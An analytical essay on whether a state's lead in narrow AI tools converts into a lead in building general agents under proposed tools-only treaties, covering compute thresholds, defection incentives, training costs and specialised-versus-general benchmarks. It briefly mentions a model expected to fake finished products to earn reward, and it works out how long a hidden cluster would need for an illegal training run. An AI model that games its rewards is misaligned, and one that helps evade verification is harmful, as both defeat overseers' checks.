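# Whether a lead in narrow AI tools converts into a lead in building general agents

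## What would a lagging state be betting on if it broke a tools-only agreement?

A narrow AI tool does one kind of task, such as predicting the shape of a protein, recognising faces or playing Go. A general agent pursues goals over many steps and across many fields, with little human direction. Some researchers who expect people to lose control of powerful general agents want a tools-only agreement, a treaty under which states would go on building tools but forbid those agents.

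A state that is losing the competition in narrow tools might break the agreement, betting that it could compete with the leader on equal terms in building general agents. Whether it could depends on conversion, the degree to which a lead in narrow tools makes its holder faster or better at building general agents. If conversion is high, the lagging state would still be losing, but with more at stake. If conversion is low, every lagging state has a continuing reason to break the agreement.

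### What the treaty would permit and forbid

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger lies in AI that combines autonomy (acting independently), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Tool AI stays under human control because its makers limit at least one of the three. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, would stay legal because it is highly capable but narrow. A bot that bids in auctions would too, because it is autonomous but neither general nor very intelligent. Systems with two of the properties, such as a self-driving car or a very capable "oracle" that answers questions but takes no action, would also stay legal, though Aguirre wants more care taken with them. Tool AI can therefore include general models as well as narrow tools, as long as the general models do not act on their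 own.

Aguirre proposes strict legal liability for systems that combine all three properties, backed by caps on computing, to keep developers from building them. No AI output could draw on more than 10²⁷ FLOP (arithmetic operations) in total, which was more than any trained system had used when Aguirre wrote. No system could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The United States and China would each have to decide against building superintelligence, and then sign an agreement with verification strong enough to show each that the other was complying.

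Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, went further and wrote out a treaty text, article by article. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. Their target is superintelligence, but since nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce it, the draft stops general AI well short of that point. It sorts training by size:

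| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors, approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese general-purpose model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the ban's threshold. To stop secret training, the draft requires every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be moved into declared, monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, so an illegal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take them about two years.

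The draft allows narrow AI in two ways. The technical body can grant exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The draft also bans research into better methods for training general-purpose systems but allows and encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, materials science, and robots for a particular job. Companies could also keep running their existing chatbots.

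The two proposals differ by a factor of a thousand in how much training they allow, which affects how close a lead in tools would bring a state to a general agent. Under Aguirre's caps, the leader could keep building large general models as long as they stayed passive. Aguirre admits in a note that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that can't easily be made autonomous, so the leader might be only one step from a general agent. Under the Scher draft, new tools would be smaller or more specialised, and the leader would have further to go.

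No state has signed either text or anything like it, and Scher and colleagues say the political will does not exist. The American and Chinese governments have agreed to much less. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in September 2026. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November the two presidents agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, without explaining how that would work. No state has therefore had a tools-only agreement to break, and the evidence on what would follow if one did is indirect. It has to come from how companies build general models today, earlier technologies in which a leader faced a new contest, counts of chips and researchers, and formal models whose inputs are mostly assumptions.

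### The argument for defection

Set out in steps, the lagging state's reasoning runs like this:

1. It is behind in narrow tools.
2. The gap will not close while the agreement holds.
3. General agents would outweigh tools, economically and militarily.
4. The leader's lead in tools does not help it build general agents.
5. So defection, meaning starting to build general agents in breach of the agreement, would restore parity.

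Being behind in tools would hurt a state. Aguirre expects tool AI to speed up medicine and science and to be "a true source of defense as well as national power". The gap may well persist, too. The Scher draft lets the leader keep improving its applications and restricts research on faster AI chips. It includes a presumption of approval for chip sales between members but not for sales of chipmaking machines, so a member with a weak chip industry could easily stay that way.

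A lagging state has less reason to gamble, however, if it can copy its way to better tools. Methods diffuse through publication, open models, copying and people changing jobs. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a follower that closes a fixed fraction of its gap to the leader each month through diffusion, which accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress in the baseline case. That figure follows from the scenario's assumptions, not from measurement, and it concerns frontier AI rather than face recognition. The gap seems most likely to last for tools whose data or workings the leader can keep to itself.

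A lagging state's decision may also depend on how long the treaty is supposed to last. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit, interviewed experts for a scenario built around tool AI, and nearly all of them preferred that future, at least for the near term. In the comments on the project's announcement, a team member described the mood as mostly in favour of an interim arrangement, which would leave general AI for later. A lagging state that expects the contest over agents to come anyway might prefer to compete now, before the leader's tools have improved for another ten years.

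The literature is split on whether agents would outweigh tools. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats general AI as a near winner-takes-all prize and concludes that states will race for it even at the risk of shared ruin. Aguirre thinks the prize is an illusion, because such systems would absorb power instead of giving it to their builders. If that is right, the lagging state should not want agents at all, regardless of what the leader can do. But a government would decide whether to defect based on its own beliefs, and many governments could believe the prize is real.

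*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, including Aguirre, 2026) presents a game-theory model that varies how much the winner gains and how bad a loss of control would be. Some settings produce a case the paper calls Subversion, which is very nearly the defection considered here. The Frontrunner is likely to win and fears catastrophe, so it pauses. The Laggard fears catastrophe less and sees a small window for overtaking, so it races.

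The fourth premise, which amounts to assuming that conversion is close to zero, is the one to test. The drafters of a tools-only agreement are in an awkward position because they are trying to make this premise true. They separate application research from general-purpose research so that permitted work does not bring anyone closer to general agents. The better they draw that line, the less the leader's years of permitted work help it build agents, and the more even the race to build them looks to a state considering defection.

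Even if all four premises hold, they do not guarantee parity. The leader might own more chips for reasons unrelated to its tools, or it might respond to a defection with something other than a race. Under the Scher draft, a state may withdraw on twelve months' notice, but it has to give up or disable its large chip clusters when it leaves, so a defector would have to cheat in secret or break the treaty openly. Other members could then respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, strikes on the hardware. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes more pessimistically that members cannot shut down each other's AI development and comply mainly to protect their reputations. Defection looks like a much better bet under Finke's assumptions than under the conditions Scher and colleagues hope for.

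*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on enforcing AI agreements through features built into chips, describes defection as a trade-off. The first party to defect raises both its chance of winning and the chance of catastrophe, and it defects if the better chance of winning matters more to it than the added risk. The more of the leader's advantage in narrow tools carries over to building general agents, the less a lagging state improves its chance of winning by defecting.

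### What a lead consists of

A "lead in tools" can mean that a state has better tools, has better means of making them, or is better at AI research. The means include compute (chips, data centres and the electricity to run them), specialised data and trained engineers. Being better at research means being better at finding new training methods, and few people do this work at the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

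These advantages often, but not always, occur together. One state might have the world's best face recognition because its police have cameras on every corner, while another has the best protein models because it owns the most chips. The first state's advantage is its stored video, which may or may not be useful for a general agent, whereas the second state's advantage is its chips, which can train almost anything.

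The fourth premise is easiest to believe about the finished tools. A narrow system needs retraining for each new task, and nobody expects AlphaGo to help run a research project. Tools that do part of the work of building agents, such as writing code or designing chips, would be exceptions. The premise is much harder to believe about compute. It could go either way for research skill, since knowing how to adapt a model to radiology is not obviously the same as knowing how to train a general one.

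Formal models tend to blur the difference between a lead in tools and a lead in building general agents. Roussel and colleagues combine computing power, research progress and GDP, among other things, into a single "capability gap", with no separate term for tools. When the gap is near zero, the dominant outcome is a race in which both sides cut corners. If a lead in tools does not help a state build general agents, it should be left out of the gap. Two states that look far apart to their own generals could then be close enough in the model for it to predict a race.

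The lead people usually measure is different again, because it covers frontier AI models in general. Finke takes the United States to be about seven months ahead of China by that measure, but a state that far behind could still have better surveillance software.

### What would count as parity

"Restoring parity" is just as loose. It could mean any of these:

- Arriving first: the defector has general agents before the leader does and stays ahead. Low conversion would not be enough for this. The defector would probably also need a head start, the time before the leader begins building agents in reply.
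- Arriving together, with agents about as capable at about the same time. This is parity in the ordinary sense, and low conversion would produce it if the two states were matched in everything else.
- Arriving later, but soon enough to deter. The leader gets there first and has too little time to exploit it before the defector has agents of its own. A defector could live with a fair amount of conversion and still manage this.
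- Holding a brief lead, which the old leader then overturns. Its value depends on what a state can do with a few months. In Gan's model, an agreement between equals holds only if a cheat would need a lead of a certain length (about seven months in the worked example) before it decided anything.

The outcome a government would settle for depends on what it thinks second place is worth. If the winner takes everything, only a lasting first place justifies breaking the agreement. If second place is tolerable, arriving late may be enough, and the lagging state can misjudge a lot and still get a result it accepts.

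### The short case on each side

The lagging state's best case is that general models come from broad data and a largely known recipe, and that nothing the leader did under the treaty improved that recipe. Both sides would be restarting general-model programmes that had been idle since they signed. A defector could also start from existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many have openly released weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty can stop people from using them.

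The leader's best case starts with its chips, because the Scher draft leaves existing AI chips in service and lets factories make more. The hardware that runs the leader's tools on the day of the defection could be training general agents soon afterwards, with many of the same engineers in charge. Gan's calibration illustrates how much compute could matter, since a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped, but only 4.4 months if it has the leader's compute. If the treaty looked more like Aguirre's, the leader would also have its passive general models, and its engineers might have little left to add except autonomy.

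## Which parts of a general agent does a maker of narrow tools already have?

A developer in 2026 builds a general agent in stages. It first trains a model on trillions of words of text, then trains that model on tasks until it can act, and surrounds it with software that supplies memory and access to other programs. Every stage needs chips. A state that has spent the treaty years building tools may have finished most of this work or almost none of it, because an agreement could permit three very different kinds of tool:

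- Single-purpose systems. AlphaFold takes the chemical sequence of a protein and predicts its shape. A face recogniser turns a photograph into a list of numbers and looks for a close match among stored lists.
- Specialised systems built on a foundation model, a large model that someone has trained on broad data. Composer 2, a programming system from the software company Cursor, is one.
- Passive general models, which answer questions on any subject but take no action.

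### Pre-training on broad data

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text, and in doing so learns languages, facts and a good deal of programming. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI used 15.5 trillion tokens for the model in *Kimi K2* (2025), and the Russian search company Yandex used 17.5 trillion for the model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026).

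A standard rule of thumb estimates training compute at six FLOP per token for every parameter (adjustable number) the model uses. Yandex's model uses about 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters on each token, which gives roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion, which gives about 3 × 10²⁴. The treaty text by Scher and colleagues would ban a training run the size of Kimi K2's and require inspectors' approval for one the size of Yandex's.

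A maker of single-purpose systems does not already have a model with the general knowledge an agent needs. AlphaFold's parameters encode patterns in proteins, and a face recogniser's encode patterns in faces. The developer would have to train a new model from scratch or download somebody else's general model. It could still use any chips it owns and its engineers' experience of running long training jobs.

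A maker of narrow tools already has a pre-trained model, but it may not have been able to train that model itself. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor tested base models and chose Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot. If the leader's narrow tools are all built on open models like this one, the lagging state can download the same models, and the leader is ahead only in what it added to them.

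Yandex took about six months to move from adapting another developer's model to building its own. The model it introduced in October 2025 was based on Qwen3-235B, an open Chinese model. For the next one, Yandex trained from scratch, rebuilt its text collection, compared alternative designs and prepared the data for reasoning and agent work. It compared the result with other open base models, not with the best closed systems. Yandex also had relevant experience, because it had already trained the Qwen model on several trillion extra tokens. A state whose engineers had only built face-recognition systems would probably need longer.

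### Training the model to act

A newly pre-trained model can continue a text, but its training data contains almost no records of agents carrying out tasks, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chipmaker Nvidia. Developers fill this gap in up to three rounds. Midtraining adds hundreds of billions of tokens of more relevant material, such as whole software projects and their change histories. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked examples. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks itself, and the training process strengthens the behavior that led to success.

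Singhal and colleagues measured how much a model gains from training on records of agents using tools. They midtrained one copy of a small Nvidia model on 100 billion tokens, about a tenth of them from agent records, and another copy on software data without those records. A third copy had no midtraining. They then fine-tuned all three identically and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well a model fixes real bugs in public software. The copy without midtraining solved 59.7%, the copy midtrained without agent records 60.5%, and the copy midtrained with them 63.5%. Most of the 3.8-point gain from midtraining came from the agent records, but the gain is small compared with the 59.7% that the model reached with fine-tuning alone.

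Reinforcement learning requires more infrastructure. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, an analysis of the model Moonshot released in July 2026, reports that Moonshot trained nine separate versions, one for each combination of three areas of work and three levels of effort, and merged them into a single model. Training and evaluation used more than 51 million sandboxes, isolated virtual computers in which the model could safely run commands. The designers also expected cheating, so in web development tasks, for example, the model received no reward if it faked the finished product.

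Some makers of single-purpose systems, such as AlphaGo's, know reinforcement learning well. But Go has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, so a Go project doesn't produce the practice environments or scoring rules needed for office work. The maker of a face recogniser may never have needed reinforcement learning.

How much of a general agent the maker of a specialised system already has depends on the speciality. To train Composer 2, Cursor built close copies of its customers' working environment and a large stock of realistic programming tasks. It also taught the model to summarise its progress so that it can continue jobs too long for its working memory. This work gave Cursor experience in building agents, and Composer 2 already works alone within one field. A hospital group that had adapted a foundation model to read X-rays would have none of that experience, though both products might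 well count as "specialised tools" under a treaty.

Breadth matters in fine-tuning too. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a model for mathematics and web research, found that fine-tuning on agent tasks alone made the model worse at interacting with its tools, and that mixing in general instructions produced a much better agent. A developer with a specialised system might therefore do better to train the broad model it was built on than to extend the specialised version into new fields.

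A passive general model may already have had part of the training an agent needs. Yandex ended its pre-training with a stage of worked reasoning and records of tool use. With the same fine-tuning afterwards, the model scored 54.2% on SWE-bench Verified, against 31.0% for a copy trained without that stage. Because the stage mixed both kinds of data, the gain can't all be attributed to reasoning, and Yandex found that reasoning examples alone did not make a strong agent. A state that had trained its passive models heavily in reasoning about mathematics and code would still need the tool-use data.

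That data is not especially scarce. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) used a published dataset to turn an existing general model, Qwen3-32B, into an agent. The largest training set held 100,000 records of tasks. On seven tests that included finance, healthcare and general assistance as well as programming, the agent had the best average of any model of its size or smaller that had open training data and came from the Qwen3 generation or earlier. The paper tried only Qwen3 models, so it can't show how much of the success came from Qwen's pre-training, though probably a lot did.

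### Software and chips

The software around an agent can be fairly simple. Composer 2 can read and edit files, run commands, and search a codebase and the web. Kimi K3's training software has interchangeable modules for tools, instructions, memory, skills and sub-agents that take on parts of a job. Moonshot and a partner released the sandbox system behind that training under a licence that lets anyone use it, as reported in Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI, kvcache-ai Open Source AgentENV To Scale Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

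A lead in agent software seems to give little advantage. According to Kimi (2026), Moonshot's product site, K3 scored 67.5 on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, with Moonshot's own agent software and 67.3 with mini-SWE-agent, an outside program. The model and the software still have to fit each other. K3's output can become unstable if the software doesn't pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it. Singhal and colleagues collected agent records from more than ten different programs because records from one program transfer poorly to others.

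Software may also be the only difference between a "passive" model and an agent. Moonshot offers K3 as a chatbot, an office assistant and a programming agent. If states had signed the Scher draft in late 2026, some of the chatbots it lets companies keep would have been agents with their tools disconnected, and the software to reconnect those tools is free. A model is really passive only if its developers never trained it to act.

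Chips are the part that a maker of single-purpose systems is most likely to have. Training small agents takes few of them. *MidTool* (2026) used 32 Nvidia H200 chips to teach tool use to general models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, then eight B200s for reinforcement learning in 526 artificial environments. K3 is far bigger, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips just to run it. Moonshot's reinforcement learning experiments on K3 with the longest working memory used no more than a few hundred. A state that analyses video from a whole city's cameras could plausibly find that many, but pre-training a model like K3 would take many more.

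### How long the remaining distance is

Yandex's model and the smaller of Nvidia's two models both use about 3 billion parameters per token, so we can use their training runs to roughly compare the compute needed to make a general model with the compute needed to turn one into an agent. The FLOP figures again assume six FLOP per parameter per token.

| Job | Developer | Tokens | Approximate FLOP |
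|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-train a general model from scratch | Yandex | 17.5 trillion | 3 × 10²³ |
| Midtrain a general model for agent work | Singhal and colleagues | 0.5 trillion | 9 × 10²¹ |
| Fine-tune it on worked examples | Singhal and colleagues | 0.1 trillion | 2 × 10²¹ |

Making the general model took nearly thirty times as much computing as the midtraining and fine-tuning together. The comparison leaves out reinforcement learning, which could add a great deal, and the failed experiments behind any recipe. Nvidia's agent was also mainly a coding agent. Still, a maker of single-purpose systems has to do all three jobs, while a maker of passive general models has only the midtraining and fine-tuning left, which take much less computing.

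The Scher draft bans further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP, and these two jobs together use about a tenth of that. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft exempts from declaration, would need about eight days for both jobs at theoretical peak speed. Real training runs reach well under half of that speed, so about three weeks is more realistic. According to *Kimi K3* (2026), K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so training it on the same 600 billion tokens would take nearly 4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is over the limit. The draft's limits would therefore make it harder for a state to turn large passive models into agents than small ones, although small models also make weaker agents.

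Specialised systems can fall anywhere between these extremes. A coding agent built on a foundation model that its maker trained is very close to a general agent, and mainly lacks training in other fields. It might even be legal under Aguirre's scheme, because it has autonomy and intelligence but limited generality. The X-ray reader is about as far from a general agent as the foundation model it was built on, assuming its maker still has a copy of that model.

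### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, offered a reason to expect that even a state with nothing but tools would reach agents first. Drexler wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, against the assumption that advanced AI would arrive as a single agent rewriting itself. The core of the argument is short:

1. Advances in AI allow people to automate and speed up human tasks, bit by bit.
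2. The parts of AI research that people still do by hand are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will automate and speed up AI research, bit by bit.

In 2019, programs were already searching for better network designs and training algorithms. Drexler expected the results to be services. A service does a bounded job with bounded resources in a bounded time, and it can be extremely capable. His favourite example is translation. A translation system would benefit from deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, but it wouldn't need plans of its own. One of the services would develop new services, so the whole collection could take on any task people asked for. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services, and it would amount to general intelligence without containing a general agent.

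In this account, agents are one more product that the services can make, which implies that a lead in tools converts strongly into a lead in agents. The leader would own the best tools for designing, training and testing AI, and could use them to build a general agent whenever it wanted one. Drexler also thinks self-modifying agents would lose their practical value "even as their implementation becomes more accessible", because services could already do the work. A lagging state that broke the treaty would therefore be slower to build agents, because it had worse tools, and would gain less from having them.

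Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the report in a forum post also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, agreed that services would probably come first but doubted that they would stay ahead. In deep learning, a single system trained on a whole task has tended to beat one that engineers assemble from parts, so Shah expected a unified agent to outperform the services at most tasks once somebody could build one. In the comments, Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, asked why nobody would assemble an agent from services, or use services to design one, as soon as it became possible. If Dai is right that somebody would, the first agents would soon follow the best services, and the owner of those services would be best placed to use the short time between them.

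Moonshot's decision to merge nine specialised versions of K3 into one model fits Shah's expectation better than Drexler's, and so does the way developers now automate AI research. Moonshot says that an early version of K3 did most of its team's work on optimising kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. K3 was therefore used in its own development. A state that gave up general models would also lose their help with building AI.

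Drexler's argument therefore applies only if the leader owns tools that do AI research, which AlphaFold and a face recogniser do not. The Scher draft would ban research into better training methods for general models, to keep the leader from getting such tools. A looser agreement that permitted powerful coding agents and passive general models could give the leader something close to the toolkit Drexler had in mind.

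### One large bill or many

OpenAI published GPT-2, an early general language model, about a month after Drexler's report. Since then, single models have learned to translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, which has changed the economics of building tools. Training a separate model for each task makes sense when training takes little compute, but it is very wasteful when good performance takes 10²⁵ FLOP, because each new model has to learn much of the same material again.

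An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Suppose instead that a general model costs $999 billion to build, and adapting it to a task costs $1 billion. For a single task the two routes cost the same, and after that they separate very quickly:

| Tasks automated | Separate tools | One general model, then adapted |
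|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2 | $2 trillion | $1.001 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

Automation spreads through the economy one task at a time on the separate route, whereas on the other route almost nothing is automated until someone has spent $999 billion, after which almost everything becomes cheap to automate.

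Suppose a leader has spent $10 trillion building ten separate tools, and none of that money has gone towards a general model. If the treaty collapses, the leader must spend the same $999 billion on a general model as a lagging state that has built nothing, so its lead in tools gives it no advantage in building agents. Once the lagging state has paid for a general model, it can also copy all ten of the leader's tools for another $10 billion, provided that adapted general models do the jobs as well as purpose-built ones. Breaking the treaty could then erase the leader's original advantage as well as start a new contest in which neither state is ahead.

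A leader that adapted one general model into ten tools has spent about a tenth as much as one that built each tool separately, and it already has the expensive part of a general agent, the model itself. If teaching the model to act costs about as much as teaching it any other task, the leader can build a general agent for another $1 billion, while a lagging state without a general model would have to spend $1 trillion.

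The example exaggerates in two ways. It sets the cost of adaptation at a thousandth of the general model's, but in the comparison between Yandex and Nvidia the figure was around a thirtieth, before any reinforcement learning. It also assumes that a state with ten separate tools would start on the general model with nothing. Such a state would already have data centres and experienced engineers, so the $999 billion presumably covers some things it wouldn't need to pay for again.

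The treaty's ban on large general models keeps the leader far from general agents, but it also forces every member to build its tools one at a time, which costs more. Members would therefore have good commercial reasons to ask for exceptions. Each exception that let a state train a larger general model would make its tools cheaper to build and bring it closer to a general agent. The leader would save the most because it has the most tools to build.

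## Does training on public data bypass the leader's specialised data?

A state with good narrow tools usually has data that its rivals can't get, such as clinical records, radar recordings or, in China's case, video from police cameras. A lagging state that breaks the agreement is assuming that it can build a general model without this data, and that the model will match the leader's tools in their own fields. It could easily build the model and then find that its radar analysis was still worse than the leader's.

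### Building the model

A developer can almost certainly build a general model without the private data of any one field. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg assembled 363 billion tokens of financial text, which its researchers thought might be the largest specialised dataset yet for a language model. Adding all of it to the 17.5 trillion tokens that Yandex used would have increased the total by about 2%. An archive of faces would help even less, since a model can't learn about law, chemistry or programming from photographs of faces.

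Some data from narrow tools would be useful for building general agents. Clinical notes, for example, record a lot of expert reasoning. But Moonshot built K3 without owning a hospital system or a camera network, and a state with enough chips and engineers could presumably do the same.

### Two specialised systems that general training overtook

It is much less clear whether the finished model can match specialised tools. The two cases people cite most often both favour the lagging state.

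Bloomberg used its financial text to train a 50-billion-parameter model, described in *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023). About half the training data was financial text and half was general text. The model clearly beat open general models of the time on financial tasks. Gideon Mann, who led the machine learning team, said the quality of such models "comes down to the data you put into them", as reported in The Decoder's *BloombergGPT is a GPT-3 level language model for the financial industry*. Training took 650,000 GPU hours and cost about $2.67 million, according to *FinGPT* (2023), a paper on a rival project.

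Within months, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared it with GPT-4, OpenAI's general model of that year, and with small models that other researchers had trained for one task each.

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the sentiment of financial news and posts | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
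| Classifying headlines about commodities | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Answering linked questions about company finances | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on three of the four tasks, and by a wide margin on the questions that required calculation. The small models beat GPT-4 comfortably on two tasks, but they needed exactly the right training data. The name finder scored 82.7 after training on similar agreements, but only 17.2 after training on general text.

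GPT-4's lead is weaker evidence about private data than it looks. GPT-4 was probably a much larger model, as Li and colleagues point out, which may explain some of the lead. Most of Bloomberg's data was also public. Of the 363 billion financial tokens, 298 billion came from crawling websites and only about 5 billion from Bloomberg's own news and analysis. GPT-4 may well have learned from many of the same pages. *FinGPT* drew on similar material, listing 19 news sources and eight social media sources. GPT-4 therefore bypassed mostly Bloomberg's work in selecting and cleaning public text.

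The other case concerns specialised methods. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, compares two of the company's systems on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. For the contest itself OpenAI built o1-ioi. Its engineers took a general reasoning model, o1, gave it extra reinforcement learning on programming, and designed a procedure for choosing its answers:

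1. Split each problem into its scored subtasks.
2. Generate 10,000 programs for each subtask.
3. Run the programs on test inputs that the model has written, and group those that give the same outputs.
4. Rank the groups with a learned scoring function and other checks.
5. Submit the best candidates, up to the contest's limit of 50 per problem.

This system scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile of contestants. Submitting 50 programs at random would have earned 156 points, so the procedure added nearly 60 points. When OpenAI later allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, against the contest rules, the score rose to 362.14, just above the threshold for a gold medal.

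OpenAI then tried its next general model, o3, on the same problems. It generated only about 1,000 programs per problem, and the engineers simply submitted the 50 on which it had used the most computation. It scored 395.64. In training, o3 had learned to check a fast program by writing a slow, simple one and comparing their answers, a procedure nobody had designed for it.

Perfecting the selection procedure in 2024 would have brought little benefit a year later. But o3 also had more reinforcement learning and fresher training data, and programming suits general training unusually well because public problems are plentiful and a computer can mark the answers. Neither Bloomberg nor the o1-ioi team held a large body of data that the general model's makers could not obtain, whereas a lagging state would face a leader that did.

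### General models in the laboratory and on robots

By 2026 general models had moved well beyond text and code. *Science Edge Evaluation* (SEE; Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can draw sound conclusions from laboratory evidence. Its 1,116 questions cover chemistry, biology and materials science, and nearly all are based on spectra, microscope images, gels and other experimental data. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, compared with 25.0% for four models with extra scientific training.

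All four science models belong to one family, Intern, so the result may reflect that family more than specialisation. Han and colleagues also warn that they did not separate the effect of specialisation from the effects of size and training. But general models took the top places, with Gemini 4 Argon at 54.9%, GPT-6 Astra at 53.7% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 53.2%, and every specialised model scored well below them.

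Even these three were wrong nearly half the time. Many of the models' mistakes came from misreading images, such as taking the wrong value off a curve. Web search raised Gemini's score only to 56.1%, and none of the ten models that also had a code interpreter did better. A laboratory that needed exact measurements would still want to keep its specialised software.

Robots are a harder test for public data, because the web contains plenty of writing about washing dishes but few records of the joint movements it requires. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave general models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. OpenAI's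 GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. None of the models got a single item of laundry into the washing machine. Across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, five dishes ended up in the rack. Artificial Analysis did not include any specialised robot models, so the test shows how far general models have progressed but not whether they have overtaken specialised ones.

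Other tests do make that comparison. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot benchmarks into one index. In November 2026, general language models ranked first and second on it, ahead of every dedicated robot model. General models are also improving very fast. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that the success rate of OpenAI's best model on 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot rose from 19.6% to 41.2% in two months. The new model unfolded a T-shirt, which no AI had managed in 143 earlier attempts on that benchmark.

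Specialised systems are still faster and cheaper. On the hardest tasks of one real-robot benchmark, the top general model fully completed one in ten, and Playground estimates that each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, by Williams (2026), researchers add that the model reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is too large to run on board, so a robot would probably need a small local model for when the connection drops. The two kinds of model can also be combined. Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026) summarises an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra shared control with π0.5, a specialised robot model, and succeeded in 48% of attempts on part of a benchmark.

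It is also unclear how much of this progress came from public data. General models control robots largely by writing code, and among 21 language models in Playground's index, those that were better at programming were usually better at controlling robots. But GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points higher than its programming scores predict, which makes its odds of beating a rival on the same benchmark roughly nine times higher than expected. Playground suspects that the leading labs have begun training their models specifically for robots, though it can't confirm this from public results. If so, the models' progress came partly from general skill and partly from data made for this training.

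### What medical data still buys

Medicine has large private archives, and the results there are mixed. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models that read medical images, pairing general models with medical versions of the same family where possible. Off the shelf, the medical models were significantly better at answering questions about images. Their average lead in diagnosis could have been due to chance, and was clearest on the kinds of images they had trained on.

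The general models improved once they had some training of their own. For diagnosis, this training was very light. The researchers left each model unchanged and trained only a thin classifier on top. On chest X-rays, the general models' average score rose from 50.4%, no better than guessing, to 84.5%, close to the best medical model. On a set of retina photographs, their average reached 77.9%, against 75.9% for the best medical model without such training.

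The comparison is a bit unfair to the medical models, which did not get the extra training in this part of the study. The general models kept a slight lead when both kinds got the extra training, on types of image that were rare or absent in the medical models' own training.

This result only partly supports the bypass, because the extra training used labelled medical images that happened to be public, about 223,000 for the X-rays and 364 for the retinas. If the X-rays had been a state secret, the general models would have stayed at 50.4% until their owners collected some elsewhere. The retina result is more encouraging for a lagging state, since a single hospital could gather a few hundred photographs quickly. A defector may often need only a modest sample from the field, which would make the size of the leader's archive less important than it seems.

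Data can also help a model that hasn't been trained on it. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) asked models to write the conclusions of 81 medical meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. It tested Google's general model Gemma and its medical version MedGemma, with and without summaries of the underlying studies. Scores run from 0 to 5.

| Model | From memory, reasoning in steps | With the right summaries |
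|---|---|---|
| Gemma (general) | 1.77 | 2.58 |
| MedGemma (medical) | 2.17 | 2.72 |

Showing Gemma the summaries improved its score by 0.81 points, twice as much as medical training did without them. With the summaries, the advantage of medical training shrank to 0.14 points.

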